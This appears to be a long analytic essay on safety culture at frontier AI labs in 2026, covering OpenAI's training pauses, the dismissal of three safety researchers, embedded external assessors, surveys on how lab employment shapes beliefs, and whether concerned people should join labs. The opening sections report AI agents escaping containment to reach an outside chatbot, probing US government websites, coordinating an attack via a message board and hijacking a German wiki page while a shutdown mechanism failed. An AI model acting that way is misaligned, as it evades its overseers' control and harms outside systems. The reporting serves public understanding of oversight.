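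The new system partly worked on 20 September, when an agent in a training run exploited a gap in the network restrictions to reach a public chatbot outside OpenAI. Monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers responded three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to end the run, according to 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, a report for China's state broadcaster. Part of the problem was that a shutdown mechanism failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported, and the authority to stop a run is of limited use without a working one. OpenAI considered the incident less severe than July's, so the 30-minute rule may not have applied.

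On 25 September OpenAI paused again, this time halting the training and testing of its latest models and their use of tools. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again. The announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

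The White House was not demanding a pause, and Donald Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But OpenAI faced pressure from members of Congress, and its leaders had already endorsed a slower pace. The company's second pause was broader than its first and followed a less serious incident, which suggests that it had become quicker to stop. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools.

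### The three dismissals

Within a week of the second pause, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

When the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The newspaper also reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October OpenAI said that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). The company called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said that the dismissals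 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the break-in.

The researchers had published a four-page letter the day before, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that people were worried about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra.

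Each gave a different account of why they had lost their job. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He said the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her the access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. In the letter, the researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The Associated Press reported that he believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for "prioritizing safety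 over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break an information rule while doing assigned work, especially when that work involves showing company secrets to outsiders, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. To tell which happened here, an outsider would need to know what each researcher shared, who had authorised it, and how OpenAI had treated other staff who did similar things. OpenAI has published none of this. It is also unclear whether Wang's case was related to the other two, apart from OpenAI announcing them together.

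The researchers wrote that the way OpenAI handled and explained their dismissal had left colleagues "afraid to speak". Their evidence is limited, since they had been out of the company for about a week and had an obvious interest in making the claim. But the claim is plausible even if the dismissals were fair. If staff know that OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact for mishandling information, but don't know what he did wrong, the safest response is to tell outsiders as little as possible. In 2024, OpenAI had also dismissed two safety researchers over alleged leaks, The Decoder reported.

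OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold the details, including its former employees' privacy and its own security. It could have reassured the remaining staff without revealing those details, for example by stating what employees may tell an evaluator, or by having someone independent of management review the cases.

People who resign can choose when to speak and what to discuss, as David Robinson did when he left OpenAI and published an essay about its safety culture. The three dismissed researchers had to begin by defending themselves, but they used most of their publicity to urge OpenAI to ensure its models can still be monitored, honour its promise to bring safety auditors inside the company, and protect open disagreement.

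### Assessors inside the company

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict what auditors could see. OpenAI did not end the work, and in mid-November it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, a safety lab; Transluce, an AI evaluator; and Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Each works within an agreed scope. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), they publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

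METR's investigation in August shows some of what outsiders can learn on such terms. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, once to answer questions raised by METR's first draft and once to supply more complete records. METR reported that the text notes any removal by OpenAI that was important to METR's conclusions.

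But OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR therefore could not examine what happened to the warning in May, the most important question about OpenAI's safety staff.

METR also disclosed that it needs good relations with AI companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. The investigators wrote that this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. Employees who fear dismissal face similar pressure to soften criticism, though an evaluator that fears losing access risks less because it has other work and can publish under its own name.

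Outsiders who have no agreement with a lab can speak even more freely. In September, before Transluce had an agreement with OpenAI, it said that agents apparently belonging to the lab had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this detail. Under the agreement, Transluce's staff can see more, but OpenAI can remove confidential details from what they publish.

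Assessors also need to know what to ask about. After the break-in, OpenAI waited weeks to disclose that one of its models had taken over a page on a German wiki and turned it into another message board for agents, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. An assessor working inside the company might have discovered this independently, but an employee who already knew could have told them quickly. METR relied on OpenAI's staff to answer questions and assemble data, and Korbak was its main technical contact.

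Outside access can't replace protected insiders, because much of its value depends on them. Employees can tell assessors which records to request, and assessors can publish criticism that would get an employee fired. This works only if staff know in advance what they may share and trust that someone other than their managers will judge any alleged breach. In 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked for an anonymous way to take concerns to an independent organisation. OpenAI now works with four such organisations, which could receive these concerns if employees felt safe talking to them.

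### What the emergency revealed about staff influence

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the people who spotted the agents in May wanted the tests stopped. The aims of the three dismissed researchers are on record, and OpenAI has partly met two of those aims by extending its monitoring and signing agreements with assessors. Before it dismissed the researchers, OpenAI had already promised to admit assessors, and several companies had committed to outside evaluation in September's White House accord. OpenAI would therefore probably have signed similar agreements without the letter, although the publicity made it harder to leave METR out.

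Before July, safety staff could build tools and report problems, but they could not make the company use the tools or act on the reports. OpenAI gave them authority to halt dangerous runs only after an accident embarrassed it worldwide. Any large lab would have had to respond to such an accident, and Anthropic also stopped training after its own, so staff pressure was probably not decisive in the pause. Their earlier work made more difference to what followed. OpenAI could extend its monitoring within weeks because its researchers had already spent a long time developing it. A company without them would have had to pause for much longer or resume with weaker safeguards.

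## Does working at a lab change what people believe?

OpenAI could extend its monitoring quickly in 2026 because safety researchers had spent years working there. But years at a lab may also change what researchers believe. Colleagues, salary or shares could lead someone who joined out of fear of catastrophe to think that the danger is smaller or the company more trustworthy. If that happens often, a lab can hire many worried people and still have few who would object to a dangerous decision.

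Some experts consulted for 80,000 Hours' 2023 review of lab careers warned that people should always assume their workplace affects them psychologically. A new employee might come to care less about safety "purely because that's the view of people around you". 80,000 Hours thought this mattered less at the leading labs, which seemed to be growing more concerned about the risks. When working at a lab changes someone's views, that is an employment effect. From outside, it can look exactly like a selection effect, in which the average opinion at a lab shifts because different people join or leave.

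### An invented example

Suppose a lab hires 100 people, 60 of whom are at least as worried about a catastrophe as the typical safety researcher outside the labs. Three years later, only 40% of the recruits who remain are that worried. Departures alone could explain the drop, even though it looks as though the lab changed many recruits' minds.

| | Worried | Less worried | Share less worried |
|---|---|---|---|
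| The 100 recruits on joining | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Persuasion: 20 worried people change their minds and nobody leaves | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Departure: 36 worried people and 4 others leave, and nobody changes their mind | 24 | 36 | 60% |

A survey of current staff can't show whether people changed their minds or people with different views left. Knowing that 40 of the original 100 had left wouldn't help unless someone had recorded what those 40 believed. A researcher would have to question all 100 when they joined and again three years later, including those who had left.

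Even then, the job might not be the cause. If 20 of the 60 worried recruits became less worried, but so did 15 of 60 similar people who had turned down an offer from the same lab, the job would explain only about five of the 20 changes. Following people who declined would also show whether outside opinion had moved. Outsiders may become more worried after a summer like that of 2026, and insiders whose views hadn't changed would then seem less worried by comparison.

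Rapid growth makes real labs even harder to study. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023 and roughly 4,500 by March 2026. Even if all 770 had stayed, they would have made up only 17% of the later workforce. Any change in average opinion at OpenAI over that period therefore depended mainly on whom it hired.

### How lab staff compare with other people

Nobody appears to have published a study that follows the same people into and out of lab jobs. The available surveys mostly compare different people at one point in time, and few separate frontier labs from the rest of the industry.

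In the largest survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. The team emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which included an answer to the open question about what worried them most. The share naming existential risk was similar in universities and industry, but this is weak evidence because only 23% of the sample worked in industry or the public sector. If they answered the open question as often as everyone else, only about 30 people outside universities named existential risk. Some of them may have worked at frontier labs, but the results don't distinguish them from researchers at other employers, such as banks.

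Researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This is consistent with the idea that commercial employment makes people complacent, but worry also varied with beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Companies that openly aim to build AGI are likely to attract people who expect it, so their staff could be more worried than other researchers even if working there didn't change their views.

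An older survey did report lab staff's answers separately. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts how far they agreed that labs should adopt each of 50 practices, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Lab staff supported the practices most strongly, with an average rating of 1.54 among 25 respondents, compared with 1.36 among 13 from civil society and 1.16 among 13 academics.

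This result is weaker than it looks. Schuett and colleagues found no significant difference on any single practice, and their test of the overall averages treated each rating as independent, although one person could give 50 of them. They also chose respondents for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, so those from labs were probably among the most safety-minded at their companies. And many of the practices were undemanding. Respondents almost unanimously supported assessing a model's risks before release, but were much less keen on avoiding sudden jumps in capability, a practice that could put a lab's lead at risk.

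Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviewees included seven people from frontier labs, four former lab researchers and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 thought that automating AI research was among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected fundamental obstacles. The former lab researchers had mixed views, but four is too few to show how views change after someone leaves a lab. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts, so the sample may overrepresent people who already took the subject seriously.

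Lab staff look less distinctive when compared with people who work on AI risk elsewhere. In May 2021, 44 people working on AI risk, including some at OpenAI, estimated the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what their users wanted. The median was 26% both at OpenAI and across everyone who named an employer other than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the median was 70%. Only 27 people named an employer, so the OpenAI group was small. In a larger survey in February 2026, 59 leading people in the field gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, but the published results don't separate lab staff.

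Newer forecasting work finds little difference between professions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the median employee of an AI company expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, the same as the median academic economist and the median member of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in 2025, includes computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry. Of 408 pairwise comparisons between these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chip company Nvidia.

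The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes closest to the study that would settle whether working at a lab changes what people believe, because it questions the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeated questioning may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and skilled forecasters answered the same question about AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology as important as electricity. About three-quarters of participants changed their answer by no more than one point.

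The Forecasting Research Institute did not separate these answers by employer, and a large impact isn't necessarily a bad one. In a later round, published in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If the institute repeats that question and records who changes jobs, it could begin to measure how working at a lab affects people's answers, but it would need many more than 20 people from the big AI companies.

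### Fear of AI and trust in the employer

Axios reported Samuel Marks's remark that senior staff are more concerned. If lab work gradually calmed people down, the longest-serving employees should be the least worried, so his remark counts against the idea that lab employees lose their fear altogether. But senior staff could have become calmer over the years and still be more worried than their juniors if they started out much more frightened than later recruits.

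Several people clearly remained afraid while working at labs. Jacob Coxon spent three years making models more capable before he resigned in September 2026. Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, wrote of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" as he changed jobs, according to VKTR (2026). But people who speak publicly about danger are a poor sample of lab employees, because those who have stopped worrying have little reason to announce it.

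People who say their views changed often describe losing trust in a company. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, could lose faith in OpenAI's commitments without changing his estimate of the danger from AI. Conversely, an employee may remain as frightened of AI as ever but become convinced that their employer is the best company to build it.

The second belief, that rivals are less responsible, matters more for how staff behave, and none of the surveys above measured it. Marks gave it as one reason developers carry on. Employees of several labs may sincerely believe their own company is more responsible than its rivals, but they can't all be right, and a survey that asked only about extinction wouldn't detect the error.

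Holden Karnofsky's case shows how hard it is to tell whether working at a lab has changed one person's beliefs. He began campaigning against the promise to pause a month after joining Anthropic full-time, which left very little time for colleagues to change his mind. His marriage to the company's president also gave him ties to it that didn't depend on his job. The pressure he felt to decide that models lacked dangerous abilities is more telling, because it could distort someone's judgement over a longer period.

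### Possible causes

Shares are the most obvious source of bias. Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that many people she knew had taken lab jobs because they feared having no economic leverage in an automated future unless they owned part of a frontier AI company. So money affects who joins a lab before it can affect what employees believe. Once they own shares, employees have a financial reason to believe their company should keep going.

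Owning shares in a lab gives staff little reason to believe that AI is harmless, because a technology powerful enough to be dangerous may also be extremely valuable. Shareholders can talk freely about extinction, but they would find it harder to accept that the company should stop or that a competitor deserves to win. Planning to give the money away doesn't remove this bias, because a donor who wants to fund good causes also wants the shares to rise. The timing of payments can affect what people do without changing what they believe. Axios noted that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had done so after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. Some may have held the same opinions for months before acting on them.

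Colleagues can push opinion in either direction. The lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed said they regularly discussed AI improving itself and that their leaders encouraged it. In academia, by contrast, one professor called scepticism a cultural norm, and a doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People at both kinds of institution may gradually adopt their colleagues' views, so a worried academic could become more worried by joining a lab. This is one reason 80,000 Hours advised lab employees to keep spending time with safety researchers elsewhere.

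Identity may also affect what people believe. Someone who has given up an academic career and worked long hours for a company will find it hard to conclude that the work made the world more dangerous, and easier to decide that the company needed people like them. People can start adjusting before their first day. A doctoral student at Berkeley told Sun that about half of her cohort had decided to finish early to take lab jobs and had chosen dissertation topics likely to help them get one. A study that first surveyed people when they started work would miss any changes they had already made to be hired.

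Insiders may also overrate their own lab because they know its precautions in detail but learn about rivals' precautions mostly from published documents, gossip and reports of accidents. This can happen even if everything they know is true. The problem is worse at large labs, where most staff see only a small part of the work.

The innocent explanation is that insiders learn true things that outsiders don't know. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that insiders had watched progress first-hand and remembered the old arguments that it would stall, which "just turned out to be false". Recent progress gives this explanation some support. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best model to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed,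 METR estimated that one of Anthropic's models had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Learning about AI risk can also make people more worried. In a survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because worried people read more about the subject, but newcomers to a lab where everyone discusses it would learn about it either way.

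One way to tell whether insiders' views reflect knowledge or bias is to show outsiders the same evidence and see whether they reach the same conclusion. METR's work inside Anthropic was a rough version of this test. METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up the company's research was close to Anthropic's private estimate, so working for Anthropic doesn't seem to have distorted that estimate much. The two organisations differed mainly over what to tell the public.

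### Evidence from other industries

Research on medicine, tobacco and the courts gives better evidence that who pays people affects what they conclude, though only some of it can rule out selection. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies reported favourable results 27% more often and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often.

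Some of that gap may be innocent, since companies have good reason to fund trials of drugs they expect to work. Companies can also choose a weak comparison treatment or leave disappointing results unpublished. None of these explanations requires scientists to change their minds, so the comparison supports caution about lab-funded research but can't show how years of employment affect a researcher's beliefs.

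Selection is an even bigger problem in the evidence from tobacco. *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the 39 that concluded passive smoking was harmless, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. The association is very strong, but the companies could have sought out scientists who already doubted the harm. Similarly, a lab's alignment researchers might be optimistic about its methods because it hired people who already were, not because it persuaded them.

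An experiment with expert witnesses avoids this problem. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from their files. They told each expert, at random, that they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. The gap was wider on the test that required more subjective judgement.

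The experts were assigned to sides at random, so the difference can't have come from prosecutors choosing harsher experts. The assignment itself changed their professional judgements within days. Judging the risk of an AI catastrophe is far more subjective than scoring a psychological test, so similar pressure could have a larger effect at a lab. But expert witnesses know that a lawyer is paying them to help one side win. Not all lab researchers see themselves that way, and some are paid to find problems. The experiment also measured submitted scores, not private beliefs, and it can't show whether an effect grows or fades over years.

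Distance from a technology can distort judgement as well. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a pattern that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie called the certainty trough, in which the people closest to a technology are less sure of it than people one step removed. They argue that AI researchers fit this pattern because their views are more varied and uncertain than the public debate suggests. If so, lab researchers should have more doubts than the executives and investors who rely on them. The interviews by Field and colleagues fit the pattern less well, because the lab researchers were more confident than academics that AI would soon automate research. But they could be confident about how fast AI would improve and still be unsure whether anyone would be able to control it.

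### What staff say and publish

People can keep their beliefs and still behave differently. Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter described pressure at Anthropic to set aside what mattered most, which is a complaint about failing to act on one's values rather than losing them. A researcher who remains convinced that a launch is unsafe might say nothing in the meeting, or write a paper about a less awkward problem, and this would affect the lab's decisions in much the same way as a change of mind.

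Open letters are a rough measure of how freely staff feel they can speak, because signatories can usually withhold their names. Signatories withheld their names about twice as often on the 2024 "right to warn" letter and the February 2026 letter about military AI as on the July letter, which the heads of several labs supported. These were different people facing different risks, but the pattern suggests that employees are more guarded about opposing their company than about discussing the danger of AI. By late 2026, staff could say publicly that AI might kill everyone without losing their jobs, but they had less reason to feel safe after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over confidential information.

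Outsiders censor themselves too. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that academics felt they couldn't discuss AI improving itself because they might lose funding. People may also soften their opinions without meaning to. In a discussion of the 2021 survey, one researcher recalled giving unusually low odds of very powerful AI arriving soon when talking to people who might be put off by higher odds. The researcher noticed this only afterwards. Public statements from both groups may therefore understate how worried they are.

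Labs have legitimate reasons to control what their researchers publish. A paper on defeating a model's safeguards could help an attacker, and a paper on training could speed up a competitor. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, 98% of respondents agreed that labs should review research internally before publication, and most of those respondents didn't work only at labs. But the people who can spot a dangerous detail usually work for the company that an unwelcome result would embarrass.

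A lab's review of research before publication can bias the published record even if every paper is honest. Suppose researchers at a lab test ten safety methods and find that seven fail. If the company releases the three successes promptly and holds back most of the failures for security reasons, outsiders will think the methods work better than they do. The researchers will know the truth but may not be free to correct them. Kokotajlo described a milder form of this at OpenAI, where he said communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI.

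Anonymous surveys could show how much lab employees hold back, if researchers compared the answers with what the same groups say under their own names. Field and colleagues kept their interviewees anonymous and let them check their quotations before publication, which probably made it easier to be candid. But the interviewees included only seven current lab researchers, too few to show how common holding back is, and most of the people invited did not agree to an interview.

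## Should safety-concerned people work at frontier labs?

People who agree that AI could kill everyone still disagree about whether to work for the companies building it. When Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, posted one word, "Sellout" (quoted in *The moral critic of the AI industry*). In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, urged lab researchers to leave. He granted in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that they had real reasons to stay, including information and resources that outsiders lack. 80,000 Hours sums up its advice as "it's complicated".

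### What a lab job offers

People who argue for joining usually start with the access to unreleased models and computing power, and the short path from an insider's research to the models people use. Commenters on *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* disagreed about how much the computing power helps. A lab researcher thought that it allowed bigger experiments but that the lab's own software made small ones slightly harder. Someone who had worked at Microsoft replied that labs also let people run many more small experiments. By comparison, some Microsoft teams had shared the equivalent of two ageing Nvidia chips, less than a student could rent.

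Access matters less for people with new ideas. Most lab researchers speed up an existing research programme, and *Reasons for and against* points out that most of the promising AI safety programmes began elsewhere. Outsiders can spend years on an idea that a lab would find too speculative, but if very powerful AI arrives soon, the idea may reach the labs too late. The access argument is therefore strongest for people who want to test, monitor or safeguard particular models.

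Someone inside a lab can also warn the public if the company is about to do something dangerous. A new recruit is badly placed to do this, because labs tend to reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, and even Anthropic no longer guarantees all staff access to its full Risk Reports. An employee can usually sound the alarm only once, because managers can move a whistleblower away from sensitive work even if the law forbids dismissal. Potential whistleblowers therefore have a reason to wait for better evidence, and may wait too long if the danger grows gradually.

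People disagree about when lab employees should blow the whistle. One commenter on Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* thought nobody had done so because models weren't yet dangerous enough, and expected insiders to sacrifice their jobs once the models were. Ellen replied that by then the companies would be too powerful to restrain, and that employees should already be exposing present harms, such as illegal material in training data.

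When Jacob Coxon resigned, his post reached an enormous audience without revealing any secrets, which suggests that a warning doesn't always require them. However, the public can't learn from a warning like his that a particular model is dangerous, which is what supporters of having people on the inside most want to know.

### Safety work that helps the company

Ellen argues that technical safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do more harm than good on average. He thinks their research can't keep up with other engineers, who keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. The research also makes the company's models easier to sell, and studying a dangerous ability may show colleagues how to build it. A safety team helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers, which critics call safetywashing.

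The best-known alignment technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, supports part of his argument. It trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, which makes the model both easier to control and more useful. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, since updated), the nonprofit 80,000 Hours accepts that this technique arguably sped up the whole field. It still guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall, though it notes that people disagree strongly about which research does.

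The lab researcher who commented on *Reasons for and against* doubted that companies need research on extinction to improve their image, since most people find the subject strange and there are cheaper ways to win goodwill. Another commenter replied that the people who take it seriously include talented engineers the labs want to hire. Anthropic's reputation for safety helped attract Coxon, for example, to capability work.

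Employees can try to limit how much working at a lab looks like endorsing it. Carlsmith published his explanation for joining Anthropic partly for this reason, and wrote that he would not feel obliged to defend the company's conduct. One reader thought the post read like "a full justification for not working at Anthropic". But few employees publish anything so critical when they join, so outsiders will often take a safety-concerned person's decision to join a lab as a sign of confidence in it.

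Carlsmith also accepted that, as a first approximation, employees strengthen whatever their employer is doing. Even if a job does enough good to outweigh this, it may still be morally impermissible to work for an institution that does more harm than good. In judging whether it is, he relied partly on a strong intuition that some people he knew, including Evan Hubinger, were right to be at Anthropic.

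### Who influences whom

In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) argued that one concerned person could not influence a company of 1,000 people locked in a race. "The influence goes entirely the other way," she wrote. In 2016 she had favoured putting safety-minded people into OpenAI, when it was small enough for them to affect its culture, but she thought that chance was gone once ChatGPT showed how valuable the product was.

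Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the post's claim of inevitable corruption did not match his impression of people at the labs. Another reader, Jason, found a narrower version of the claim worth considering. He suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them. That can't be true of everyone, because across a whole company the influence people exert must equal the influence they receive.

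Jason's point doesn't show that a particular recruit will have no effect, though it is a good reason for modest expectations. A commenter on Ellen's post argued that colleagues' beliefs tend to converge, so a company where some people argue persuasively that AI could kill everyone will take the danger more seriously than one where nobody does. The commenter thought a worried engineer might be more persuasive than a safety researcher, because colleagues can dismiss a safety researcher's warnings as part of the job.

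80,000 Hours advises people not to treat influencing a lab's culture as a big reason to join. It warns that someone who argues badly can make colleagues think the case for caution is weak, and says that people take criticism more seriously from a high performer. An employee who wants influence therefore has to do the job well, which in capability work means helping the lab build more powerful models.

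### How responsible employees can make up an irresponsible company

Even if a lab's employees keep their beliefs, the company may not act on them. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* explains this with a deliberately simplified choice. A company can either take a 10% chance of destroying the world, with no benefit if the world survives, or lose 20% of its market share for certain.

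A company can't lose more than everything it has, so in purely financial terms human extinction is no worse for it than bankruptcy. If a company must choose between a 10% chance of extinction and losing 20% of its market share, and its value is proportional to that share, the risk costs it 10% of its value on average, while caution costs it 20%. A company that cared only about money would therefore accept any chance of extinction below 20%, even though all of its employees might prefer to lose the market share.

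A company can win over reluctant people with enough pay or a chance to shape the future. Some would still refuse, but the argument in *Irresponsible Companies* is meant to work even if every employee is decent. Fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, may also push executives towards profit. The paper does not treat this duty as the main cause, partly because it is unclear how it applies to an uncertain risk of extinction. The duty may serve mainly as an excuse for not making trouble.

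Selective hiring could have a larger effect. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and applicants' estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 20%. If the company hires only people whose estimates are below 5%, the average estimate will be 10% among applicants but 2.5% among staff. Employees will sincerely support the gamble without anyone having to lie to them. A company might also favour people who are reluctant to speak up, or whose circumstances make them compliant.

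Employees who do recognise the danger face a coordination problem. If the company replaces anyone who objects with someone who complies, each objector loses a job without changing the decision. Refusal works only if enough colleagues and potential recruits refuse too. But replacing people causes delays, and the new hire is usually less skilled, so *Irresponsible Companies* still recommends that people refuse to do what they think is wrong.

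The company may also divide the information needed to recognise the danger among teams that rarely talk. If recognising it takes three facts and each of three teams knows only one, nobody will object. A company could even employ a team that understands the whole risk, as long as it isolates and underfunds the team until its members leave.

Many ordinary management practices have similar effects. A company can promote people with convenient views, set up decisions to favour one side, or fund safety teams according to how much they help the business. Employees may also choose teams whose members already agree with them. All of this can happen without a coordinated plan, because companies that survive competition tend to have habits that protect their profits.

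*Irresponsible Companies* presents these mechanisms as possibilities and doesn't measure them. A commenter called leogao, who works at OpenAI, thought some were real and others weren't. Leogao called selective hiring "very real", because many people who fear extinction refuse to join OpenAI and those who care a lot often leave under the stress. Leogao estimated that the vast majority of OpenAI staff did not take the risk of extinction seriously.

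But leogao doubted that compartmentalizing information explained much. Teams in large companies don't talk to one another unless someone makes them, and more information would not have changed many people's minds about extinction. Funding had a clearer effect. Alignment projects did much better if they made models more capable or prevented an embarrassing failure in a current product, so researchers drifted from the problems of future models to those of current ones.

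Leogao knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on fears of extinction, and considered that case complicated. Leogao evidently wrote this before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Those cases are also disputed, but they make dismissal look like a more serious risk for staff who speak to outsiders.

Another commenter thought the objection neglected what employees believe about competitors. Many would accept a risky decision because they expect that if their employer goes bankrupt, a less responsible company will take its place. Those employees would be agreeing with the company rather than going along with it against their will, though they may be wrong about the competitor.

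The structural objection is a good reason not to trust a company merely because its employees are kind and worried, but it doesn't show that a concerned person should refuse to work there. If selective hiring makes a lab careless, a recruit who doesn't share the usual optimism slightly weakens the effect. How much this helps depends on whether the lab lets that person influence decisions, and on who would otherwise have the job.

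### The replacement calculation

The arguments for and against joining can be combined in a simple sum:

Net effect = (your safety contribution − your replacement's) − (capability and reputation you add) − (what you would have done outside)

The "capability and reputation" column covers what you add to the lab's capabilities and reputation beyond what your replacement would have added. The numbers below are invented. Each unit represents the same amount of risk, added in that column and reduced in the others.

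| Situation | Your safety work | Replacement's safety work | Capability and reputation added | Your work outside | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety job, strong runner-up | 10 | 8 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Safety job, weak runner-up | 10 | 3 | 1 | 4 | +2 |
| Same, but the research also greatly improves products | 10 | 3 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Safety job, strong runner-up, no useful work outside | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
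| Capability job | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | −6 |
| Capability job, equally skilled runner-up, no useful work outside | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

In the first two rows, you do excellent safety work, but joining does good only if the runner-up is much worse than you. If the runner-up is nearly as good, joining does harm. With the other numbers fixed, joining is worthwhile only if the runner-up would achieve less than 5 units, half as much as you.

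Nobody outside a lab can measure how good the runner-up for a job is, and the evidence conflicts. According to *Reasons for and against*, far more people want to join the labs' safety teams than the teams can hire, which suggests strong runners-up. But 80,000 Hours thinks a job offer is a reason to believe the recipient would do the job better than the next candidate. It also takes high pay and fast hiring as signs that the labs are short of talent. If they are, a lab might leave the post empty when a candidate turns it down.

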